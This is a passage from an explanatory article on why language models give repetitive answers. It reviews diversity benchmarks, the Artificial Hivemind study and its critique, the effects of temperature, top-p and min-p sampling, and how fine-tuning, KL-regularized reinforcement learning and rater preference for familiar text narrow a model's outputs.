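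Comparisons within model families are also inconclusive. From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the overall score rose by nine points and prose variety fell by almost ten, which is consistent with a trade-off. The GLM models improved overall from version 4.5 to 4.7 and again to 5, but their prose variety fell from 69.0% to 61.5% and then rose to 77.3%. Prose variety rose with size in Ministral 3 (65.2% at 3B, 70.6% at 8B and 74.9% at 14B) but fell in Llama 3.1, from 77.7% at 8B to 65.5% at 70B. Llama is the only family in which both NC-Bench and NoveltyBench found a large loss of variety between about 8B and 70B.

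These scores deserve less weight than the research results. The leaderboard gives no method for calculating prose variety, so the score may describe the wording inside each story rather than differences between stories. The scores also depend heavily on settings. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 73.1% at temperature 1 and 59.0% at temperature 0, a larger gap than the one between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4.

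Reasoning allows a cleaner comparison because some models can answer with or without it. On NC-Bench, turning reasoning on raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall score from 82.6% to 90.1% and Gemma 4 31B's from 86.9% to 91.7%, while their prose variety changed by less than two points. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that reasoning improved Qwen3 32B's task fulfilment on two of their three tasks and changed its entropy by at most 0.06. It seems that reasoning can make a model better at a task without making it noticeably less varied.

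Training a model to reason may have a different effect from switching reasoning on. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues tested was more accurate than its base model but wrote stories that were more alike. Both findings could be right, because the reasoning version went through a lot of post-training, which changed its weights, whereas switching reasoning on or off doesn't change a model's weights.

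Story quality is also hard to track from 2025 into 2026. A widely used benchmark by Lech Mazur has models work ten assigned elements into a short story. The research group Epoch AI keeps a copy of the results for 50 models in *Lech Mazur Writing*, where the scores out of ten end in August 2025. The benchmark has since switched to comparing pairs of stories, and the new ratings can't be put on the same scale as the old scores. It therefore has no single measure of quality to compare with variety for models from both years.

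The biggest gap in the evidence is that none of the studies above counts how many distinct stories, ideas or opinions Gemma 4, gpt-oss, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5 or Kimi K2.6 gives when asked the same thing ten times. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are also missing from the NC-Bench leaderboard.

The closest available substitute covers only one-word answers. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models, including many recent open-weight ones, to name something from each of up to 96 categories, such as trees or cheeses, eight times per category. It records how many different answers each model gave, but its main score measures how unusual a model's answers are compared with all the other models' answers, which is a different property from variety. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight attempts, while most models chose something else.

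## Do different models give the same answers?

Answers from two different models are usually less alike than two answers from the same model, but more alike than answers from two people. Someone who is tired of one model's answers can therefore get some variety by switching to another. The size of the gap between models and people is uncertain, because the best-known study of the subject collected no answers from people.

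### The Artificial Hivemind study

For *Artificial Hivemind* (October 2025), Jiang and colleagues gathered 26,070 open-ended requests from real conversations with GPT-4 and chose 100 that people had confirmed were open-ended. They tested more than 70 open and closed models, sampling 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The main results cover 25 models, the strongest or largest from the major families.

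The researchers embedded the 50 answers that a model gave to the same request and averaged the similarity between pairs. The average was above 0.8 for 79% of these sets of answers and above 0.9 for 44%.

Different models also gave similar answers. Average similarity between the answers of two models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the three models come from different companies. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, which is less surprising because they share a developer.

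The study's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models, the answers appeared to form two groups. The larger group described time as a river, and the smaller one described it as a weaver.

Jiang and colleagues concluded that combining several models may not produce real variety. They did not establish why models give similar answers, but suggested that developers may share data sources or train on text that other models wrote. In a report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned of "shared blind spots and correlated errors" in uses such as medicine and education.

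### Why a similarity of 0.8 needs a comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is high compared with the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues measured between answers to different requests. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this measurement and got a median of 0.11, with 99.95% of pairs scoring below 0.8.

The similarity between answers to different requests is an easy baseline to beat. One request asks for a blurb about an invented religion, and another asks what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Answers to these two have no topic in common, so almost any two answers to the same request will be more alike, whoever wrote them. Two people writing a metaphor about time would both mention time, probably in a sentence or two of similar English.

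Testing whether models converge on ideas requires knowing how similar two answers to the same request are when their ideas differ. Scores for many such pairs form a reference distribution, the range of scores to expect without convergence. Passing a similarity threshold is evidence of convergence only if few pairs in the reference distribution pass it.

Schaeffer and colleagues built this reference from the original study's data, using answers from 43 open-weight models to 50 of the requests. They identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways. First, a clustering program grouped the answers to each request by their embeddings, and pairs from different groups had a median similarity of 0.72. Second, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 requests and labeled each answer with its core idea, without seeing the embeddings. Pairs with different core ideas had a median similarity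 of 0.70.

Many pairs of answers with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, still scored above the 0.8 similarity threshold (32% by the clustering method and 20% by the labels). Similarity is only a moderate guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shares an idea scores higher than a pair that doesn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

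A single similarity threshold can't suit every request. By the clustering method, the typical similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.26 for one request and 0.90 for another, and it was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests.

Some convergence remains after this stricter comparison, but its size is unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues write that real pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They got this ratio by dividing the original paper's 61.2% by their own 32% and 20%. But the 61.2% comes from a test of another sampling method, min-p, and compares each model's answers only with its own. In their own data, 28% to 44% of all pairs answering the same request passed 0.8, about 1.4 times the share among pairs with different ideas. That ratio probably understates the effect, since "all pairs" includes the ones with different ideas.

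The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models, but this finding also lacks a point of comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if the answers did not depend on which model wrote them. No one has measured the number for 25 truly different writers.

### One dominant metaphor and a long tail

The two groups in the time example came largely from the way the answers were plotted. In the data from 43 models, a two-dimensional plot captures only 18% to 19% of the variation between answers. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had Claude Fable 5 read all 2,150 answers and record what each compared time to. The most common comparison was a river, at 90.2%, followed by a thief, at 4.5%. Weaving, the supposed second group, appeared in only 3.3%.

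The rest were rare comparisons, 144 different ones in all. That count overstates the models' range, because 66 of the comparisons appeared only in the answers of QwQ-32B-Preview, which replied with lists of ideas.

This correction doesn't make the models look more varied. Among the 1,995 answers that used exactly one metaphor, 92% used the river, which is arguably more uniform than two clusters would be. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are disputing the two-cluster description, not claiming that the answers are diverse.

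Their better argument is that answers about time are unusually uniform. The table shows five of the twelve topics on which they collected metaphors from 15 closed models. The second column is the share of 100 answers, sampled across the models, that gave the most common idea. The last column is calculated from the paper's measures of spread within each model and across all models.

| Topic | Share giving the commonest idea | Similarity, same model | Similarity, different models |
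|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 68% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Love | 41% | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Friendship | 36% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Food | 24% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Nature | 23% | 0.79 | 0.59 |

Two-thirds of the answers about time gave the same idea, but fewer than a quarter of those about nature did. On all twelve topics, answers from different models were less alike than answers from the same model, by 0.13 to 0.20. A user who wants a second metaphor would therefore do better to ask another model than the same one again.

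Newer models don't seem to repeat themselves less. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805 across the 15 models, most of which are newer than those in the original study. This matches what Jiang and colleagues reported.

### What the revised paper concedes

Jiang and colleagues have since revised their paper. They kept the same numbers but softened three of the claims that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise.

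| Subject | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphors about time | The answers form "just two primary clusters" | They form "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection" |
| Pairs of answers to different requests | A baseline for judging similarity | "only a reference for the similarity scale, not a matched baseline" |
| Remedy | Solutions "are needed at the model training level" | Training is "another crucial component of a broader, multifaceted approach" |

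According to the new wording, the two clusters are a feature of the picture and may not reflect how many ideas the models had. The new wording about unrelated pairs is a larger concession, because those pairs were the only reference for the similarity scores. Without a matched baseline, we can tell from the scores that answers to one request are close together, but not whether they are closer than they should be.

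The claim about training was based on the finding that min-p restored little variety. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that one method's failure is weak evidence about others, and that rewording the request raised their measures of variety. The revised paper accepts that changes made when the model is used are also part of the solution.

Jiang and colleagues have not withdrawn their main claim. The revised paper still describes a "pronounced" hivemind effect, uses 0.8 as its marker of repetition, and includes no answers from people.

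### What answers from people would settle

Agreement between models isn't always a fault. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes a test in which Cody Collier put everyday questions to 65 models from 30 companies. The models named *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time when asked for a book that would change the user's life. When asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named something. Many human advisers might also recommend an index fund, but probably far fewer readers would choose the same book. This was one person's experiment, and it included no human answers to test either guess.

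The models' preference for the river metaphor may also come from people, who have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, the ancient Greek philosopher. If nine people in ten would choose a river, the models are reproducing a human habit, but if only three in ten would, the models are giving a narrower range of answers than people do. Both possibilities fit the existing data, so Schaeffer and colleagues recommend collecting human answers to the same requests and comparing how often people and models choose the most common idea.

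Human answers would also improve the reference distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues built theirs from models' answers, so the 0.70 to 0.72 includes any style that all models share. If answers from people with different ideas scored much lower, more of the similarity would come from the models and less from the request.

Answers written by people are hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three requests but did not use it because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. The requests in the original study still have no human baseline, though two other studies have compared models with people on different material.

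Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people. The tests asked for unusual uses of objects such as a fork, chains of associated words, and ten words as unrelated as possible. Because the answers were short, shared habits of phrasing had little room to make the models look alike. The statistical tests used seven models, each from a different developer, so that related models wouldn't inflate the result. The models matched or beat people on the originality of individual answers, but their answers were much more like one another than people's were. Telling the models to be more creative reduced the difference only slightly. The study doesn't show whether this holds for longer writing.

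Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, followed the original design more closely. They took 390 open-ended requests in 13 languages from a crowdsourced collection of conversations, in which most requests had about three answers, each by a different person. They sampled 50 answers per request from each of 23 open-weight models, keeping Jiang and colleagues' temperature, top-p and embedding model.

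| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Different models | 0.750 |
| Different people | 0.657 |

Again, answers from two different models varied more than two answers from the same model, but less than answers from two people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 gave answers that were more alike than people's. The other eight pairs all included Gemma 3 270M or Qwen3 0.6B, two tiny models whose text in languages other than English often broke down into nonsense. Different models' answers were also more alike than people's in every one of the 13 languages except Basque.

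The difference between models and people is less certain than these counts suggest. The models' answers were about four times as long as people's (2,337 characters against 585), and length can affect similarity. Davey and colleagues checked this for repeated answers from one model by cutting every answer to its first 500 characters, which barely changed the result. They report no such check for answers from different models, and they used only one embedding model to measure similarity between models.

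According to a summary of *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Hu, Underwood and colleagues, 2026), different models' answers are similar in meaning but differ in form. Embedding similarity hides this difference because it mainly measures meaning. Switching models might therefore change an answer's style more than its meaning.

Davey and colleagues also found that a model's repeated answers were further from human variety in languages it translated into well. They describe this as a trade-off between performance and diversity. Part of the effect may arise because a weak model's garbled sentences differ from one another and so count as variety.

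Their data can't settle the question about the river, because three human answers per request are enough to estimate average similarity over hundreds of requests but too few to estimate how often people choose the most common idea for any one request.

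## Can sampling settings bring variety back?

Sampling settings can bring back some variety, but not much before the text starts to break down. Raising the temperature makes a chat model's less likely answers more common, but it usually increases nonsense faster. Settings that discard unlikely tokens remove the nonsense, but they often remove good alternatives too.

### What each setting does

To apply a temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures increase the probability of the most likely token, and as T approaches 0 the result approaches greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal.

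Three other settings discard tokens before the draw and rescale the rest:

- Top-k keeps the k likeliest tokens.
- Top-p goes down the list from the likeliest token and stops as soon as the probabilities kept add up to p.
- Min-p keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the likeliest one. At a min-p of 0.1, a token needs a tenth of the top token's probability to stay.

The table shows how these sampling settings affect the toy chat model from the first section, with each metaphor treated as a single token. The last column gives the effective number of metaphors, calculated from the collision probability.

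| Setting | River | Thief | Weaver | Tide | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, nothing discarded | 90.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| Temperature 0.6 | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 1.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 63.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 9.5% | 2.2 |
| Temperature 3 | 50.4% | 19.2% | 16.2% | 14.2% | 3.0 |
| Top-k 2 | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
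| Min-p 0.1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Min-p 0.1, then temperature 2 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Temperature 2, then min-p 0.1 | 63.8% | 15.0% | 11.6% | 9.5% | 2.2 |

The base model had 2.9 effective answers at a temperature of 1, and the chat model is about as varied at a temperature of 3. Raising the temperature would solve the problem if a model only ever chose among four good metaphors.

The last two rows show that the order of the steps matters. When min-p comes first, it removes "thief", whose probability of 0.05 is below the cutoff of 0.09. When temperature comes first, it narrows the gap between "river" and the other words before min-p is applied. In general, applying a min-p of m after a temperature of T keeps the tokens whose original probability was at least m^T times that of the top token. At a temperature of 2, a min-p of 0.1 therefore keeps every token that was originally at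 least 1% as likely as "river", which includes all four metaphors.

### Why heat damages text faster than it adds variety

Unlike the toy model, a real model has a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point. Each of these nonsensical tokens has a tiny probability, but there are many of them, and raising the temperature increases the smallest probabilities by the largest factor.

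Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99.9%. If the other 0.1% belongs to a single good alternative, a temperature of 2 raises that alternative to about 3%. If the 0.1% is instead spread evenly over a thousand nonsensical tokens, the same temperature raises their combined share to 50%.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example in which a model continues a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". At a temperature of 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3%, and all the tokens outside the top six share about 0.1%. At a temperature of 3, "light" falls to 34.4% and those other tokens rise to about 46%.

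The software applies the setting at every token, so the errors accumulate. Suppose 0.1% of the probability at each step lies on tokens that would derail the text. The chance that a 500-token answer contains none of them is then 0.999^500, or 61%. If that share rises to 1%, the chance falls below 1%. In the example with a thousand nonsensical tokens, a temperature of 1.2 is enough to cause this rise, but it would increase the toy model's variety only from 1.2 effective answers to 1.4. The estimate is pessimistic, because models can recover from some odd words and the share of nonsense varies from step to step.

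Accuracy on school mathematics shows the same pattern in practice. These are Nguyen and colleagues' GSM8K scores for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Temperature | Nothing discarded | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.9% | 84.9% | 84.9% |
| 0.7 | 81.5% | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| 1.0 | 75.2% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| 1.5 | 10.4% | 48.4% | 67.3% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

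The paper also gives results for a min-p of 0.1, but at temperatures of 1.5 and above the results are identical for the 3B and 8B models, probably because of a copying error.

Min-p delays the collapse, but at a temperature of 2 the model still solves fewer than half as many problems as it does with greedy decoding. A stricter min-p can recover the accuracy, but only by removing most of the alternatives. Mistral 7B scored 40.4% at a temperature of 3 with a min-p of 0.7, about the same as its 39.4% with greedy decoding. By the formula above, that setting keeps only tokens that were at least a third as likely as the top one before temperature was applied.

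### Whether heat changes the ideas or only the words

Guo and colleagues raised the temperature for six chat models of about 7 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier, and had them continue stories. The vocabulary became more varied, and the stories stayed nearly as relevant to their openings. Sentence structure did not become more varied overall, and for two of the models it became less varied. Variety of meaning did not change consistently. Tevet and Berant had also found that sampling settings mostly change the form of a text. However, Guo and colleagues compared stories written from different openings, so their result does not directly show whether a higher temperature gives more varied answers when a user repeats the same request.

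A moderate temperature will probably change a story's wording more than its plot. A story has few points at which the plot is decided but hundreds at which the model picks between near-synonyms, and the model may also be almost certain about the plot and less certain about the wording. For example, a model that gives "river" a probability of 99.9% and "thief" 0.1% would still choose "river" 97% of the time at a temperature of 2.

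### The dispute over min-p

Min-p was meant to make high temperatures usable. Its threshold rises with the model's confidence. In the rainbow sentence at a temperature of 3, min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight", while top-p leaves a long list that includes "water" and "a". Where a story could continue in many ways, min-p keeps many tokens. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that it improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was one of the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference.

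Nguyen and colleagues ran two main tests of variety. In the first, Mistral 7B attempted each GSM8K problem several times, and its majority answer was scored. They measured variety by how widely the embeddings of the correct solutions were spread. Over 20 settings of each method, min-p gave better combinations of accuracy and variety than top-p.

In the second, 54 people rated stories that Llama 3 70B wrote in response to "Write me a creative story?" For each setting, everyone read the same three stories and scored the set from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity, so a high score could reflect a lucky set rather than a better setting.

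Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed this evidence and found no general advantage. (Schaeffer is also the first author of the 2026 critique of *Artificial Hivemind*.) They raised several objections to the human ratings:

- People had also rated stories sampled with temperature alone, but the original paper left out these scores, a third of the total.
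- The paper's significance test pooled all the settings, including a top-p of 0.1, which is so strict that it almost amounts to greedy decoding. Stories written with it scored about 2 for diversity.
- In the looser settings, where variety matters most, min-p was significantly better in 5 of 12 comparisons. Only one of these survived a correction for running many tests, and it concerned quality, not diversity.
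- In the written comments, more people preferred temperature alone than preferred min-p.

They also reran GSM8K on nine models, each in a base and a chat version, with 31 temperatures and up to six values for each of the other settings, using about 6,000 hours of GPU time. More attempts give a method a better chance of finding a good setting, so they compared each method's best score from an equal number of attempts. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer (2025) reports that the choice of method made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p was better for the other three. After the min-p team pointed out that most of the models needed a different prompt format, a second run gave nearly the same results, except that min-p did better on two Gemma 2 chat models. These runs measured only accuracy, so they do not test the finding about varied correct solutions.

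The original paper's creative writing scores are also weak evidence. A model judge compared each method's answers with answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Min-p won 52.0% of the time and top-p 50.4%, each with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Min-p's best result, 56.5% at a temperature of 1.5, fell to 52.9% when Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with a different random seed.

### How the min-p team responded

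Nguyen and colleagues responded by revising their paper. They added the missing scores, withdrew a claim that 54,000 software projects used min-p, and thanked two of their critics. They said the first human test had shown such small differences because the software they used discarded tokens before applying the temperature, the order that leaves only "river" in the toy case.

They then ran a second human test with software that applies temperature first. People now read one complete story per setting and were told to mark down incoherence. This table gives the scores for top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.1.

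| Temperature | Score | Temperature alone | Top-p 0.9 | Min-p 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quality | 7.4 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| | Diversity | 6.7 | 6.2 | 7.0 |
| 2 | Quality | 1.0 | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| | Diversity | 1.1 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 3 | Quality | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| | Diversity | 1.1 | 1.3 | 5.9 |

Both sides say these results support them. At a temperature of 3, only min-p produces readable stories, which is what Nguyen and colleagues designed it to do. They argue that comparing methods at the same temperature reflects how people choose settings. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody needs a temperature of 3 if every method does better at a lower one. In their revised paper, Nguyen and colleagues accept that scores at high temperatures may be lower than the best scores at low ones.

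On variety, the critics have the better argument. With min-p, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 moved the diversity score only from 7.0 to 7.1, less than the uncertainty in either number. The revised paper reports one large gain, a diversity score of 7.8 with a min-p of 0.05 at a temperature of 2, but Schaeffer and colleagues say the published data give 5.8. The score also can't measure how much repeated answers differ, because people read only one story per setting.

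### A test on repeated answers

In a more direct test, reported in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues again measured how similar one model's answers are, this time with a min-p of 0.1, a temperature of 2 and no top-p. Near-identical answers became rarer, but 81% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. In the main test, which used top-p at a temperature of 1, 79% of the sets of answers had an average similarity above 0.8. If the 61.2% and 79% figures are comparable, the new settings reduced repetition noticeably but left most of it. The study changed the temperature and the sampling method together, so the results don't show which one reduced the repetition.

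Answers with different ideas can also score above 0.8, so some of the remaining similarity is not repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues argue in their 2026 critique that the most likely explanation for the result is that min-p does not increase variety.

### What developers recommend

Developers of current open-weight models generally recommend a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as training left them. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, ran 15 open-weight models at what they describe as the providers' recommended defaults:

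| Models | Temperature | Top-p | Top-k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, OLMo 3 and 3.1 Think, gpt-oss, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro | 1.0 | 1.0 (off) | off |

The list gives identical values for models from five developers, so the researchers may have filled in some of them themselves. Anyone using one of these models should check its own documentation. The list also gives a top-k of 1 for Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. That would be greedy decoding, so it is probably a misprint for top-p.

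These defaults guard against nonsense but don't widen the range of answers. In the toy case, a top-p of 0.95 removes "weaver" and "tide" and lowers the effective number of answers from 1.2 to 1.1. DeepSeek's settings would keep all four metaphors, so comparing models at their own defaults is partly comparing their settings.

None of the listed defaults includes min-p. Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting it between 0.05 and 0.1, and note that Unsloth, which compresses models to run on smaller machines, suggests 0.05 for its version of DeepSeek R1. Unsloth says it does this to keep out very rare tokens, which makes the answers more reliable but no more varied.

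## Why does training for good answers narrow the range of answers?

Post-training narrows a chat model's answers for several reasons, and their effects can add up. The examples the model imitates may have little variety. Rewards then turn small preferences into large differences in probability, and the people who supply the preferences tend to favour familiar text. The format in which the model receives a request can also make its answers more alike.

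### Imitating a few teachers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the example answers. If 95% of the examples compare time to a river, a model that imitates them perfectly will make the same comparison 95% of the time, however varied the base model's answers were.

Developers often use other models to write the examples. The examples for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues found that this version lost most of its variety during SFT. The developers then trained this narrowed model further to answer without reasoning, using examples from more sources, and it regained a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data, but the new examples also left out the reasoning and added other tasks, so the number of sources was not the only change.

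*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) compares base and chat models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time", and a model judge labelled features such as the location, the genre and the main character's name. The variety of the stories increased with model size among base models but decreased with size among chat models. When the researchers ran SFT themselves, the models that fitted the training examples most closely wrote the least varied stories, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

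A larger model can copy a narrow set of examples more exactly, which may explain why the larger chat models in NoveltyBench usually gave fewer distinct answers. But the evidence is only a correlation, and the public chat models had probably been through other kinds of post-training too.

Training a model to imitate examples doesn't narrow its answers if the examples are varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the models started out less varied than people, with a collision probability 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and with enough examples all four came close to that level. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions, and fine-tuning reduced their variety towards the human level.

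### How a small preference becomes near-certainty

Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning (RL) both favour answers that score well. If a developer trained only for the highest average reward, the ideal model would always give the top-scoring answer, even if others scored almost as well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which also helps to keep the text coherent. Training then tries to maximise:

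average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, take the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, and average this over the new model's answers. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal model then has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1

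DPO has no separate reward model, but Song explains that it derives from the same objective.

Suppose the base model in the toy case goes through this training with β = 0.1, and raters mildly prefer the river.

| Metaphor | Starting probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Starting probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.50 | 1.00 | 22,026 | 11,013 | 90.2% |
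| thief | 0.20 | 0.80 | 2,981 | 596 | 4.9% |
| weaver | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1,808 | 362 | 3.0% |
| tide | 0.10 | 0.78 | 2,441 | 244 | 2.0% |

The result is the chat model from the first section. A very small preference can produce it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise choices into rewards, a reward gap of 0.20 means that raters pick "river" over "thief" only 55% of the time. Training on that preference makes "river" 18 times as likely as "thief", up from 2.5 times.

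A weaker penalty increases the effect. With the same rewards, "river" gets 56% of the probability at β = 1 and 99.9% at β = 0.03.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that it does, because every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes the model towards collapse and that the penalty only counteracts this, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. Both positions fit the formula, but the second is closer to what a user would notice. At β = 0.03 the toy model can still produce all four metaphors, but it would choose one other than the river only about once in 1,400 answers.

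### Is reinforcement learning "designed to mode collapse"?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of RL often produces collapse even when it works perfectly. The paper examines the ideal model that the formula describes, and counts it as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability.

When rewards differ, a weak penalty concentrates almost all the probability on the best answer. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of two answers that start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1. With the penalty weight β set to 0.001, which they say is common, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

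But when answers earn equal rewards, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so their probabilities keep the same ratios whatever the value of β. In mathematics, for example, every correct answer usually earns 1 and every wrong answer 0. If all four metaphors earned 1, the model would stay at 50/20/20/10. Measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction doesn't raise an unusual answer relative to a common one with the same reward either, though some researchers do this because they expect it to preserve more variety.

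When all correct answers earn the same reward, RL removes the model's errors and leaves its correct answers as varied as before. GX-Chen and colleagues treat this as collapse because a correct answer that starts out rare stays rare, but it would be more accurate to say that RL is designed not to add variety here.

In practice, training can narrow a model's answers more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β and several random seeds, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers in all but one run. Most runs, but not all, settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula predicts the same mix of 1s and 2s in every run, so some of the narrowing must come from the training process.

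One possible explanation, proposed in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a real model may be unable to reach the ideal mix. Suppose a model can keep all four metaphors only if it also writes nonsense 2% of the time, as the starting model does. Its average reward is 0.98 and its penalty is zero. A model that always answers "river" has a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 0.71 × β, so it scores higher whenever β is below about 0.028. At β = 0.001, training favours the narrow model for a gain of two percentage points in accuracy.

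A weaker penalty doesn't always reduce variety. If "tide" earned a reward of 1.00 and "river" 0.80, "river" would be more likely at any β above about 0.124, "tide" would be more likely below that, and the two would be about equally likely near the crossing point. *SAGE* (2026) describes methods that weaken or remove the penalty in RL with checkable answers. These methods can help a model solve more problems when it has many attempts, but they often make training unstable or reduce accuracy on a single attempt. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the RL stage of Olmo 3 has no KL penalty at all, so the formula doesn't describe it directly.

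GX-Chen and colleagues also assume that each answer has a fixed reward, regardless of the other answers, so the tenth river metaphor gets the same reward as the first. If the reward took the other answers into account, the ideal model would be different. The formula magnifies every difference in reward, including any caused by errors in the scoring model.

The paper's own test on open-ended requests showed little narrowing. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.01 distinct answers on a NoveltyBench test set before training, and 3.96 and 3.88 after training with two standard RL methods. Both drops are smaller than the standard error of about 0.25. But Qwen3-1.7B had already been through post-training, so it may have had little variety left to lose.

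### Why familiar answers earn higher rewards

If equally good answers earned equal rewards, the formula would preserve the variety among them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that equally good answers earn unequal rewards because raters prefer familiar text. They call this typicality bias and base the claim on psychological research showing that people like things more after seeing them often and are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process.

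They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with the same correctness rating. To measure familiarity, they used the average log probability that a base model gave to each answer's tokens. They then fitted this equation:

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the base model)

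If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. It was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

If the answers are equally good, putting this reward into the formula raises every starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. In the toy model, where no metaphor is better than any other, the probabilities go from 50/20/20/10 to about 74/12/12/3 when α equals β. When α is twice as large as β, "river" reaches 88%. The estimates of 0.57 and 0.65 can't be used directly in this calculation, because they come from averages per token and the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

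A weakness of the test is that two equally correct answers can differ in quality. A clear explanation may deserve a higher helpfulness rating and also use more predictable words, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for clarity. Correctness also matters less for jokes and stories, where typicality bias should reduce variety most. The evidence that raters favour predictable text is therefore stronger than the evidence that they favour it among equally good answers.

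Reward models can add distortions of their own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), certain surface features of an answer had an average correlation of +0.36 with the preferences of models trained on preference data, and −0.12 with people's preferences. The models therefore tended to reward features that people slightly disliked. The study did not measure familiarity, so it supports typicality bias only indirectly, but it shows that a reward model can learn preferences that its raters don't have.

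### Elias and the lighthouse

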